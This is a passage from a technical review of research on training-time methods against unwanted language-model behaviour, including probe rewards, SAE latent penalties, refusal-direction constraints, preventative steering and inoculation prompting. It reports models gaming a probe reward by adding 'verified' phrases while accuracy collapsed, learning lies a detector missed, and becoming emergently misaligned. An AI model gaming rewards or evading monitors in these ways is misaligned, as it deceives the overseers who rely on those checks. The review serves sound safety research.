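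They then trained the model for 100 steps with the probe's score as its only reward. In a run that started from a model already trained with an exact checker, the probe's average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while the checker's fell from 0.57 to 0.32. In a run that started from the model before any RL, the share of correct first answers fell from 29.0 to 7.3 per cent. The two runs ended 31 and 48 points below the model trained on the checker, which got 55.0 per cent of first answers right.

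Correct solutions in the probe's training data tended to contain phrases such as "step by step" and statements that the answer had been verified. In the run from the earlier model, every reply ended up with at least three such markers, compared with 15 per cent after ordinary training, and the markers were no longer related to correctness. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe their reader as frozen, but they reloaded it from the latest checkpoint each round. Keeping it permanently frozen would probably not have prevented this result, because the model evaded the probe through its text.

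They also report that after this training, steering along the probe's direction began to affect accuracy, by 8 points more than steering along a random direction at one strength. With about 97 prompts, that difference is less than one and a half standard errors. The collapse in accuracy is far too large to be noise, so it is good evidence that this failure can happen. But it comes from a course project with one small model, one puzzle and one run from each starting point, so it is weak evidence about how often the failure would happen in larger models.

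### What separates the successes from the failures

The table lists the main experiments. The AUROC is for replies from the task itself, except where noted.

| Experiment | Activations read | AUROC | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Steering RL Training*, penalty | Apparently the model in training | 0.99 | 200 | No hacking |
| Wong and colleagues, general probe, penalty | Model in training | 0.84 | 400 | Most runs hack, with drift |
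| Wong and colleagues, task-specific probe, penalty | Model in training | 0.98 | 400 | Hacking suppressed, drift on new seeds |
| Wong and colleagues, medical screening | Model in training | 0.65 | 400 | Sycophancy down 22 points |
| Wu and Tang, scaled reward | Model in training | 0.97 | 200 | Hacking at 15 to 25% |
| Prasad and colleagues | Original model | 0.94 (false-claim probe) | 360 | Hallucinations down 58%, 10 points from the model itself |
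| Yeung and Ramaswamy | Latest checkpoint | 0.98 | 100 | Accuracy down 22 to 25 points |

Which network the probe reads affects the kind of evasion more than whether evasion occurs. Reading the original model removes the reward for drift, but Cundy and Gleave's models still learned to tell lies that their frozen reader missed. The probe's AUROC does not predict the result either. A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 led to the collapse on Countdown, while one with 0.65 helped with medical sycophancy. Researchers measure AUROC on replies from before the probe affects training, and optimisation then changes which replies the probe scores.

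Longer training is probably not the main reason the December and November coding results differ. With the general probe, hacking and drift both appeared within the first 200 steps, so the December runs were long enough to show them. The task-specific probes suppressed hacking in both studies, which suggests that the difference comes mainly from the data used to fit the probe.

The KL penalty can't explain the differences either, because Wong and colleagues, Wu and Tang, and Yeung and Ramaswamy all set β to 0.001. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers include this penalty because a model may otherwise exploit errors in the reward. At 0.001 it offers almost no protection. Going from hacking in 0.09 per cent of replies to hacking in all of them requires a KL divergence of at least ln(1/0.0009) ≈ 7, which lowers the standard objective by 0.007, while an undetected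 hack adds 3.0. Cundy and Gleave's models mostly lied at any β below 0.05 when the detector was mediocre, and none of the coding studies tested a penalty near that strength. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (2026) instead applies a KL penalty only to the model's predictions on the prompt, leaving the reply unpenalised. Hacking stayed below 3 per cent on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100 per cent.

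The rest of the reward seems to matter more than any of these settings. Prasad and colleagues never rewarded a hallucination, and their model could earn reward by admitting uncertainty. In the coding and medical tasks, the ordinary reward favoured the unwanted behaviour, so the probe had to outweigh it. Easier problems helped because honest work earned more reward on them. Yeung and Ramaswamy's reward had no independent term for correctness. When they multiplied the same probe's score by the checker's, so that a wrong answer could earn at most a tenth of the full reward, the collapse disappeared. After 100 steps, 61.1 per cent of first answers were correct, compared with 58.3 per cent for a model trained on the checker alone.

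## Holding chosen features in place, and tracing how the behaviour returns

The conflict in BLOCK-EM is milder than in the coding and medical tasks, because a model can give bad financial advice without becoming misaligned in general. Ustaomeroglu and Qu let the model learn the advice but penalise changes in 20 SAE latents that they link to general misalignment. This prevents most of the misalignment over one epoch (a single pass through the data). Over several epochs the misalignment returns, and they run tests to find out how.

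### Choosing latents that cause misalignment

A latent can become more active during fine-tuning without contributing to the misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore choose latents by steering along them. They start with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a misaligned copy, made by fine-tuning on the financial advice for one epoch. Their SAE has about 131,000 latents and reads the output of layer 20 of 32.

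1. They run both models on 44 prompts that invite misconduct and calculate how much each latent's average activation differs. The 250 latents that rose most and the 250 that fell most become candidates.
2. They steer along each candidate at a fixed strength. Pushing the original model in the direction of the change should induce misalignment, and pushing the misaligned copy the other way should repair it. They add the two effects together and keep up to 80 latents.
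3. For each remaining latent, they find the greatest strength that leaves no more than 10 per cent of replies incoherent, measure both effects again and select the best 20.

These pushes are large enough that a latent might pass the test even if fine-tuning makes little use of it. In step 2, the push meant to induce misalignment is 0.7 times the typical length of an activation vector.

Some of the chosen latents rise with misalignment (K⁺) and others fall (K⁻). With the one-sided penalty on both groups, the complete training loss is

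L = L_SFT + λ · mean[ Σ_K⁺ ReLU(z_k − z_k^base)² + Σ_K⁻ ReLU(z_k^base − z_k)² ],

where the mean runs over the reply tokens in the fine-tuning data. If a latent in K⁺ has an activation of 0.2 in the original model and 0.5 in the trained one, it adds 0.09 to the penalty at that token.

Penalising 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment. This control is fairly easy to beat, because most SAE latents are inactive on any given text, so a random set would rarely trigger the penalty. Penalising the 20 latents with the largest shifts, chosen without steering tests, was a harder comparison and reduced misalignment only partially. Assigning latents to K⁺ and K⁻ at random made the method much weaker, as did constraining only one of the two groups.

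Misalignment fell as the set of penalised latents grew from 1 to 20, with a sharp drop at around 13. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised only the three latents added as the set grew from 10 to 13, misalignment changed little. No single latent seems to be a bottleneck, so even a short run may have several partly interchangeable directions.

### Results after one epoch

Ustaomeroglu and Qu had two language models judge replies to 29 general prompts that had not been used to choose latents. With λ = 1,000, misalignment after training on financial advice fell from 40 to 21 per cent. With λ = 100,000, it fell to 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of replies were incoherent. When the researchers trained only the layers up to layer 20, where the penalty applies, misalignment fell from 38 to 3 per cent and incoherence stayed near its usual level.

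The same 20 latents also worked for other kinds of bad advice. Averaged over six domains, with λ = 13,000, BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment by 93 per cent. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and the models' success at giving the narrow bad advice fell by a relative 4.14 per cent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the whole procedure on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-7B and again found large reductions in misalignment.

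The transfer between domains suggests that different fine-tunes rely on much the same mechanism. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) supports this with evidence from attention heads. Three of the five most important head locations were the same in all its fine-tuned models, and restoring the original contributions of a model's top five heads reduced misalignment more than restoring random heads did. But these models had no constraint during training, so they don't show which routes remain once a developer blocks the usual one.

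The test has only 29 prompts, so each one accounts for 3.4 percentage points. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that measured rates of emergent misalignment depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and may not separate misalignment from a loss of ability. Ustaomeroglu and Qu partly address this by using two judges and counting incoherent replies separately. The drop from 40 per cent to about 3 is too large for these problems to explain, but small differences between variants mean little. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also give three inconsistent sets of figures for their best variant, with 42 latents. For example, its relative gain on the narrow task is 40 per cent in one passage and 25 per cent in another.

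### Comparison with other methods

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with preventative steering, inoculation prompting, a KL penalty and steering applied only after training. They varied the strength of each method and plotted the reduction in misalignment against the change in task performance, averaged over the six domains. BLOCK-EM had the best trade-off across the range.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. Preventative steering cut general misalignment by 96.6 per cent on average, a KL penalty by just over 91 per cent, and inoculation prompting with a generic instruction to be evil by about 42 per cent. Independent tests like this are useful because researchers often tune their own method more carefully than its rivals,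 but these figures come from single runs.

Preventative steering therefore suppressed general misalignment about as well as BLOCK-EM does, but it was weaker on the narrow task. With either preventative steering or the KL penalty, models showed on average about half as much of the narrow bad behaviour as after ordinary fine-tuning. This agrees with Ustaomeroglu and Qu's comparison, though the two studies measure task performance differently. The KL penalty also prevented the model from learning arithmetic with redefined operators, a harmless task that requires answers very unlike the original model's.

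Kaczér and colleagues also tried a constraint that doesn't select particular features. It penalises the squared distance between the trained and original activations at every fifth layer, and it had almost no effect on misalignment. A stronger penalty might have worked better. Still, this result and the random-latent control both suggest that the choice of which features to hold in place matters a great deal.

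Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not compare BLOCK-EM with the method that did best overall in Kaczér and colleagues' study. That method adds 5 per cent of ordinary instruction data, choosing examples that misaligned models predict much less well than the aligned model does. It cut general misalignment by 94.3 per cent and left the narrow behaviour at about its usual level. It changes which behaviour the data reinforce instead of acting on the activations, so it leaves less pressure for training to reroute.

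### Why misalignment returns in longer training

For runs of several epochs, Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept the learning rate constant at half its usual starting value. Misalignment gradually returned even with strong penalties, much as the two-weight model predicts when a block leaves other routes open.

Pressure towards general misalignment continues even though the task only requires bad financial advice, probably because a model that has learned only the narrow behaviour can still lower its loss by becoming generally misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone if a KL penalty is used to encourage this, but that general misalignment achieves a lower loss and is more robust to perturbations.

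Stopping training sooner can sometimes avoid the problem. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the task before they become misaligned, and that early stopping usually prevents misalignment while keeping over 90 per cent of task performance. In the BLOCK-EM experiments, though, unconstrained models were already 40 per cent misaligned after one epoch, so a developer would have to stop before the first epoch ended.

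Misalignment could return because the model has found another route, or because the penalty is too weak to hold the original latents in place. If the penalty is too weak, those latents should move and the penalty should rise along with misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tracked the penalty across epochs and found that it stayed near zero, which favours the explanation that the model found another route.

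But a penalty near zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers only replies in the fine-tuning data, which are about finance, while the misalignment appears on other prompts. The original latents could stay inactive on financial questions and become active on those other prompts. In the one-epoch runs, the penalty was also near zero at every strength, yet raising λ from 1,000 to 100,000 cut misalignment from 21 to 2.8 per cent. Either very small changes in the latents matter, or a high λ restrains training in some broader way.

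The checkpoint they examined in most detail raises a similar doubt, because some of its misalignment may never have gone away. They trained it for two epochs with λ = 3,000, less than a quarter of the strength used for the 93 per cent result, and 32 per cent of its replies were misaligned. The rate was already 21 per cent after one epoch at λ = 1,000.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations for the behaviour's return, which could all be partly true. The latents may no longer represent what they did at the start, later layers may bypass the constraint, and other directions at layer 20 may produce the same behaviour.

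### Drifting features

The penalty is computed with a fixed SAE, so if fine-tuning changes how the model represents misalignment, the 20 latents could stay at their original values while the model represents the concept elsewhere. The gradient passes through the SAE's encoder into the layers below, so it carries the same detailed information about the latents as it would about a frozen probe in the loss.

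Ustaomeroglu and Qu think drift is unlikely to be the main cause. They cite earlier findings that many SAE features keep their function when a base model becomes a chat model, and they show that after two epochs the SAE still reconstructs layer-20 activations well. However, reconstruction tests the whole dictionary, and it can remain accurate overall while 20 of 131,000 latents change their role.

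In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence that directions also move during ordinary fine-tuning. They studied the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in a model's activations, which strongly influences whether the model refuses. They fine-tuned three chat models for ten epochs on logical reasoning and general dialogue, extracted the direction again at several checkpoints, and measured its cosine similarity to the original. The similarity fell throughout training, most sharply in the first epoch. The direction drifted strongly in the deeper layers of all three models.

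The drift of the refusal direction is a reason to doubt that misalignment latents stay stable, though it doesn't show that they drift too. A more direct test would be to steer the model along the original 20 latents after misalignment has re-emerged. If steering no longer repaired the misalignment, that would mean the latents had drifted or the behaviour had moved to other directions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu instead reused the latents' earlier steering scores. If drift is part of the cause, it might help to refit the latents during training, as Libon and colleagues did with their probes.

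### Bypass by later layers

The penalty at layer 20 has no direct effect on the weights in layers 21 to 32. Those layers could learn to produce misaligned replies from activations that look normal at layer 20. To test this, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all of them and repeated the long runs. Misalignment still returned, so it doesn't require changes to the later layers, though such changes might still contribute when those layers aren't frozen.

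Activation patching gives more information about where the behaviour arises. A researcher runs two models on the same text, copies an internal activation from one into the other, and lets the second model continue. If the behaviour disappears, the replaced activation carried something the behaviour depended on. Ustaomeroglu and Qu copied activations from the original model into the re-emerged checkpoint with the 32 per cent misalignment rate.

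In one experiment, they replaced the activations only on the prompt tokens, at one layer at a time, and then let the model write freely. Replacing them at earlier layers reduced misalignment more than at later layers. None of the replies became incoherent, so general damage to the text can't explain the reduction.

In the other experiment, they left the prompt alone and replaced each new token's layer-20 activation with the original model's as the fine-tuned model wrote. Misalignment fell from 32 per cent to zero, even though the later layers kept their fine-tuned weights. No replies were incoherent, and 2 per cent were refusals.

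This is strong evidence that the later layers can't produce the behaviour on their own in this checkpoint. It is much weaker evidence about rerouting within layer 20, because the patch replaces the entire activation vector, so the original 20 latents and any new directions return to normal together. A simple failure to hold the original latents would give the same result. To tell this apart from rerouting, one could restore only the part of the activation that lies along the original latents and see whether misalignment persists.

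### Other directions at the same layer

If the signal is present at layer 20 and the original latents show little activity, it must lie along other directions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched for these by repeating the selection procedure with the re-emerged model in place of the misaligned copy, and found 20 latents that could still steer the behaviour. The score adds the misalignment induced in the original model to the misalignment repaired in the other model. It averaged 14 percentage points for the new latents and 24 for the original set.

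This supports the idea that the behaviour was rerouted through weaker directions, like the second weight in the two-weight model. Some of the difference in scores may be because the re-emerged model had less misalignment to repair. The scores also come from steering, so they show that pushing along these latents can change the behaviour, but not that the re-emerged model was using them without steering.

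Ustaomeroglu and Qu next trained for several epochs while blocking 100 latents, a set that combined finance latents with latents from the re-emerged model. Misalignment stayed consistently lower than with the original 20, but it did not disappear.

They read this as further evidence that the new latents carry the returned behaviour, but the larger set has five times as many latents. In their one-epoch experiments, larger sets generally reduced misalignment more, and the latents' source made little difference once they accounted for size. They did not test a set of 100 finance latents, which might have done just as well. That control would show whether the re-emerged model had moved to particular new directions or whether wider coverage helps regardless of which directions are covered.

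The frozen layers and the second patching experiment make a bypass by later layers an unlikely main cause. The case for directions at layer 20 that the penalty doesn't cover is reasonable but indirect, since it relies on steering scores and on a penalty measured on financial text. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also favour this explanation, and it fits their results better than a weak penalty does, but they haven't traced a path through the new latents that produces misaligned replies.

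### Constraining the refusal direction

Du and colleagues also tried to hold a direction in place, for a different purpose. Fine-tuning on harmless data often makes models more willing to help with harmful requests, and they suspected that drift in the refusal direction was a cause. Their method, ProCon, uses the loss

L = L_CE + α · Σ |r·x − r·x₀|,

where L_CE is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, r is the original refusal direction at a layer, x is the current activation and x₀ is the original model's activation on the same token. The sum runs over every layer and every reply token. Unlike the penalty in BLOCK-EM, this one resists movement in both directions.

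With α at 0.1 or 0.2, the models learned the task normally but became only somewhat safer. With α at 1 or 2, they were safer still but improved less on the task. Because drift was sharpest early in training, Du and colleagues then applied the strong setting only during a warm-up, followed by ten epochs of unconstrained fine-tuning. The warm-up took about four epochs for the two Llama models and sixteen for Qwen2. In another version, adding 1,000 examples of safe behaviour to the data allowed them to halve the warm-up.

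The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, meaning that the reply contained none of a list of standard refusal phrases.

| Training | LLaMA2 7B | LLaMA3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.1 | 5.7 | 18.9 |
| No constraint | 61.2 | 71.3 | 69.1 |
| Light constraint throughout | 28.8 | 62.7 | 36.3 |
| Strong warm-up, then no constraint | 20.5 | 37.9 | 33.5 |
| Strong warm-up and safety examples | 12.9 | 9.2 | 17.6 |

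Accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within about one percentage point of unconstrained fine-tuning in every constrained run in the table. Much of the improvement in the last row came from the safety examples, which on LLaMA2 reduced the attack success rate to 35.3 per cent without any constraint. The refusal direction also drifted less in the constrained runs.

Safety still declined under a light constraint, especially in LLaMA3, but this isn't good evidence of rerouting. Stronger constraints gave more protection, so the light one may just have been too weak. Constraining only the last layer protected the models less than constraining every layer. This could be because other layers offer alternative routes, or because Du and colleagues add up the penalty over layers, so covering every layer also makes the total penalty stronger.

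The warm-up result is harder to reconcile with BLOCK-EM, where misalignment returned while the penalty was still active. After the warm-up, much of the protection survived ten epochs with no penalty, and keeping a light constraint gave small and inconsistent gains. The difference is probably due to the training incentive, because reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue don't reward compliance with harmful requests. The model refuses less largely as a side effect of learning something else. Du and colleagues suggest that the damage comes mainly from the large early updates, when the training loss is high.

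A harder test by Du and colleagues supports this reading. They added 100 examples of compliance with harmful requests to LLaMA2's training data, so that training did reward the unwanted behaviour. A light constraint lowered the attack success rate by only 11 points, from 67.1 to 56.0 per cent, compared with 32 points on the harmless data. The warm-up version lowered it to 39.8 per cent. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found that a KL penalty's protection against emergent misalignment was similarly fragile, because a little training without the penalty brought the misalignment back.

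The refusal direction may be a poor guide to safety, even if a constraint keeps it stable. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in turn, mixing in a small set of safety examples. Some runs trained on the safe replies, while others only matched the original model's output scores on those examples. On Mistral, training on the replies rotated the refusal direction more than matching the scores did. Yet it cut successful attacks by an average of 51 points from the starting model's rate, compared with 5 points for matching the scores. Much of that gain came from refusing too often, as refusals of harmless requests rose by 53 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tries to protect a region spanned by several directions, and distinguishes activations moving out of that region from changes in the region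 itself.

### When an edit stays but the behaviour returns

A feature constraint acts throughout training, so it can prevent a model from using the original route again. An edit made once, before training, leaves the model free to rebuild that route. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether ordinary fine-tuning does so. They altered the weight matrices W that write to the residual stream,

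W′ = W − a·d(dᵀW),

where d is a unit-length direction and a sets the strength. The vector dᵀW lists how strongly each input to the matrix writes onto d, so with a = 1 the edited matrix writes nothing there. Changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens the direction instead.

Glass and colleagues used the edit to suppress refusals in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and then fine-tuned all the weights on general instruction data. About 0.1 per cent of the replies in that data were refusals. On average, this fine-tuning removed 69 per cent of the edit's effect on refusals. Reinforcement learning with a reward model removed only 2 per cent. Glass and colleagues advise against treating this as a comparison of the two training methods, because the data and settings differed. The supervised fine-tuning runs used a learning rate ten times higher and more than twice as many steps.

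In a second arm, Glass and colleagues strengthened a direction for brevity, which reduced the average reply from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. After reinforcement learning the average was 59.4. Supervised fine-tuning preserved the effect fully in three Llama models but reversed most of it in Qwen3-14B and all of it in SOLAR-10.7B. They had expected brevity to last better than the refusal edit because little in the data directly opposed it. In the brevity arm, they trained unedited models for comparison only with reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much supervised fine-tuning changes reply length by itself.

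The edit remained almost intact in the weights. Across all 20 runs, fine-tuning restored an average of 0.4 per cent of the original strength along d, and always less than 2 per cent. Updates were nearly three times larger along d than along random directions, but they hardly resembled the pattern that the edit had removed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.07 in the runs with complete removal.

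This result rules out one simple explanation, that gradient descent restores the old weights. It also differs from the prediction of the two-weight model, in which w₁ would regrow faster than w₂ if a developer set w₁ to 0 once and then trained freely, because w₁ has the larger coefficient. A constraint that was too weak can't explain the result either, because Glass and colleagues applied no constraint during training.

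Fine-tuning may have restored the behaviour through d itself rather than through another direction, by changing the matrices so that they write onto d in response to different inputs. Under plain gradient descent, each step changes dᵀW by a multiple of the inputs present at that step, so even a small update can match the relevant inputs closely. If the original pattern had length 1 and a cosine of 0.05 with those inputs, and the new one has length 0.02 and a cosine of 0.5, the new pattern would write a fifth as much onto d as the old one did, although its weights are only 2 per cent as large.

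Measuring activations along d in the fine-tuned models would show whether this happened. Glass and colleagues state as limitations that they did not apply the steering again or trace the mechanism behind the recovery. Their result is therefore strong evidence that behaviour can return without fine-tuning undoing the weight edit, but weaker evidence for a separate route through the activations.

In a closer test, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained models on safe replies, extracted a new refusal direction from each checkpoint, and removed it from the residual stream while the model responded to harmful prompts. On Llama, most refusals survived, so removing the direction no longer controlled the behaviour. The model may have come to refuse through several directions, or a single direction extracted at a fixed layer may have become a poorer estimate of the mechanism.

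## Adding the unwanted direction, or an equivalent prompt, during training

A feature constraint keeps the activation along a behaviour's direction near its starting value when training on the data would otherwise raise it. Preventative steering instead adds the direction to the activations during training, so the model has to change less to fit the data. For example, a developer fine-tuning a model on useful replies that also flatter the user could add the direction for flattery during training.

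1. The developer extracts a flattery vector v from the starting model as a difference of averages. The vector stays fixed from then on.
2. On every forward pass during fine-tuning, a short piece of code adds αv to the residual stream at one or more layers. The loss is the usual one, and measures how well the steered model predicts the training replies.
3. Back-propagation updates the weights but not v, which is a constant.
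4. After fine-tuning, the developer deletes the extra code and uses the trained weights alone.

The gradient shows how this differs from minimising a probe's score. Let h be the activation at the steered layer. With preventative steering, the signal that flows back into the layers below is

∇L_task(h + αv),

whereas with a probe penalty it is

∇L_task(h) + λ·p(1 − p)·w.

The last term rewards any change that lowers the probe's score, even if the replies stay the same. Steering adds no term that measures how far the model's own activations point along v, so moving flattery to a different direction doesn't lower the loss. The vector only changes the point at which training evaluates the task gradient. If the steered model already assigns high probability to the flattering replies, that gradient puts little pressure on the weights to produce flattery.

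If adding αv makes the model produce more flattery than the training replies contain, the weights will cancel the excess, as in the two-weight model. For example, they might write part of −αv into the residual stream. This cancellation would also weaken anything else that v carries.

### Learning facts without more hallucination

The loss of accuracy on new facts, mentioned earlier, comes from a fuller comparison in *follow up experiments on preventative steering*. A model has no grounds for either a true fact from after its training cutoff or an invented claim, so the two look much alike to it. Training on new facts could teach it only those facts, or could make it generally willing to state things it doesn't know.

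The 1,000 facts are about events after December 2023. Chen and Arditi had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write them and turn each into 20 short question-and-answer conversations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these while adding a hallucination vector at every layer. For comparison, they tried steering at inference, which means subtracting the vector while the finished model writes its replies. A judge scored hallucination from 0 to 100 on 200 replies to 20 questions. The table shows results at the steering strengths that brought the score back to its starting level.

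| Method | Coefficient | Hallucination score | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | about 20 | about 6% |
| Fine-tuning without steering | – | raised | 93% |
| Steering at inference | 2.0 | about 20 | 37% |
| Preventative steering | 1.25 | about 20 | 79% |

Fine-tuning without steering gained 87 points of accuracy. Preventative steering kept 73 of them, and steering at inference kept 31. Steering at inference also reduced performance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, while preventative steering preserved it. The comparison is fair because the methods were matched on hallucination, but it covers one model and one kind of data. The model may never have learned the facts behind the 14 points that preventative steering lost, or it may have become too cautious to state them.

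Chen and Arditi also added the vectors while training on two benign datasets, one of ordinary medical answers and one of answers the model had written itself. Without steering, training on these datasets did not produce evil, sycophancy or hallucination. Steering cut sycophancy and hallucination to about zero, the side effect reported earlier, but barely changed MMLU scores.

The model's own answers make the cleaner test. Training on them should leave the model where it is, on average, because

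Σ_y π(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

Adding the vector makes the model in training differ from the one that wrote the answers, so the gradient pushes it back towards those answers. The fall in sycophancy is therefore good evidence that the weights learned to counteract the vector. It is less clear whether a developer should welcome the fall, because a model that had become needlessly disagreeable, or that declined to answer, could also score near zero, and a multiple-choice test wouldn't reveal the problem.

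### Weaker suppression in three models

Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data that directly show sycophancy or hallucination, while adding the matching vector at a single layer. Without steering, the training raised trait expression from 4–34 per cent to 89–100 per cent. The table shows the trait expression that remained at a coefficient of 3, the strongest setting. The last column gives the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that succeeded without steering and at a coefficient of 3.

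| Model | Vector | Trait remaining | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

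Replies stayed coherent, and MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs. A developer who checked only those two measures would have missed the change in refusals.

With the hallucination vector, most of that change had happened by a coefficient of 1.25, when hallucination was still above 96 per cent. Training on hallucination data had made the models far more compliant, and Tang and colleagues suggest that steering may mainly counteract this. The vector might contain a general willingness to answer, in which case it would have absorbed that willingness more completely than the hallucination.

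With the sycophancy vector, the shifts were smaller and differed between safety tests. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the HarmBench figure was unchanged, while compliance with the unsafe prompts in XSTest rose from 42 to 59 per cent. On Llama, the HarmBench result got worse and the XSTest result got slightly better. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller shifts could be noise.

### One layer or every layer

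Chen and Arditi returned hallucination to its starting level with a steering coefficient of 1.25, but Tang and colleagues still measured 77.3 per cent hallucination on the same model with a coefficient of 3. The most visible difference between the two experiments is that Chen and Arditi steered every layer.

Steering at every layer rather than one could matter in two ways. First, vectors added to the residual stream at all 28 layers of the Qwen model accumulate, so unless each one is scaled down, the later layers receive a far larger push than a single vector gives them at the same coefficient. Second, when only one layer is steered, the layers below it run on unaltered activations, so the vector can't supply any part of the trait that originates there. If only the total push matters, a larger coefficient at one layer would close the gap. In Grant and colleagues' runs, the "evil" score kept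 falling up to a strength of 9, so it is plausible that Tang and colleagues stopped raising the strength too early.

The data also differ. New facts are true, and training on them causes hallucination only as a side effect, whereas Tang and colleagues trained on examples of the trait itself, so the vector had much more to account for. But preventative steering can also suppress a trait strongly when the data are bad. Kaczér and colleagues, whose results are reported above with those of BLOCK-EM, used it to remove nearly all general misalignment.

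There doesn't seem to be a direct test of this. Settling it would require comparing steering at one layer with steering at all layers, on the same model and data, with strengths chosen so that both settings elicit the trait equally before training starts.

### A formula for explaining away

Bhalla and colleagues treat steering, prompts, reward penalties and data filtering as versions of one operation, which they call explaining away. They start from the ideal solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, split the reward into concepts and take logarithms:

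log π*(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + (1/β) Σᵢ log cᵢ(x, y) + K(x)

Here cᵢ scores how clearly reply y shows concept i, and K doesn't depend on the reply. Let u be flattery, and suppose that a prompt P_u raises the probability of flattering replies by

log π₀(y|x, P_u) − log π₀(y|x) ≈ λ log c_u(x, y).

A steering vector can play the same role as the prompt. In either case, the weights only have to learn the rest of the increase in flattery that the reward favours. If what they learn stays the same after the developer removes the prompt, flattery keeps a coefficient of 1/β − λ instead of 1/β. For example, suppose the reward would multiply the odds of a flattering reply over a plain one by nine. If the prompt already multiplies them by three, the weights learn the other factor of three, which remains when the prompt is gone. This is the constant offset of the two-weight model, expressed in probabilities.

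Bhalla and colleagues first tested the idea on traits they had planted in the training data for Llama-3.1-8B, such as overconfidence and a tendency to mention goblins. They rewrote replies to 5 per cent of the prompts in Dolci's supervised data and made new preference pairs for 5 per cent of the prompts in its DPO data. Steering, inoculation prompts and reward penalties all reduced the planted traits substantially. Deleting individual tokens worked less well for traits that spread over a whole reply.

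The methods worked less well on behaviour that Dolci already taught. DPO on the original dataset made models comply with more harmful requests. Inoculation prompts gave no consistent improvement here, so Bhalla and colleagues dropped them from this test. They also tried to strengthen refusals by steering while the model processed the preferred replies, but this worked poorly and left the refusal vector with less control over whether the model refused. A vector recomputed from the trained model was also less effective than before, though the drop was smaller. They attribute this to training bypassing the vector because the data taught the opposite behaviour. Steering on the rejected replies worked better.

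This result looks like rerouting, even though the method has no probe to evade. Adding a direction reduces the pressure on the weights only if the direction helps predict the training data. If it makes the data harder to predict, gradient descent can lower the loss by working around it, just as it can by working around a block.

On the cluster of physics prompts, the best intervention lowered user praise on average, but not by a statistically reliable amount. Sycophancy was difficult to reduce for another reason, which is that the model already scored high on broader sycophancy tests before DPO, and a reward penalty could only return it to roughly that level. The formula predicts this because explaining away removes a concept from what training adds and leaves π₀ unchanged. Chen and Arditi's steering could push sycophancy below its starting level because their vector supplied more sycophancy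 than the data contained.

### Asking for the trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting supplies the trait through a temporary instruction and leaves the training replies unchanged. Two groups published the method in October 2025.

Wichers and colleagues tested this method on code that cheats its tests, restaurant reviews with a misleading cue, toxic forum replies and sycophancy. For sycophancy, they trained Gemma 2B Instruct on problems about greatest common divisors. In every example, the user proposed a correct answer, and the reply praised the user, confirmed the answer and then worked through the problem. Ordinary training on these examples still taught the model to confirm wrong answers. Most of the training prompts that said the user was right reduced this tendency, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the task.

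The results depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Telling the model to "behave" as if the solution were correct worked far better than telling it to "respond" as if it were. Training with prompts that asked for praise made the model praise users less, but it still agreed with their mistakes.

A model can also agree with the user less often without correcting them. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that, on a version of the divisor task rebuilt to prevent shortcuts, inoculation rarely led models to reject the false answer and give the right one.

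The other group, Tan and colleagues, showed how selective the method can be. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they asked for Spanish in the training prompt, the model later answered in English, often in capitals. Asking for capitals instead led it to answer later in Spanish with almost no capitals. They then trained models on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, adding the same prompt each time, "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data.

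The effect varies widely in size between studies. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent in three 6.9-billion-parameter models. MacDiarmid and colleagues, whom Riché and colleagues cite, found reductions of 75 to 90 per cent in production reinforcement learning. The protection was weaker in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison and in the LeetCode runs, both described earlier.

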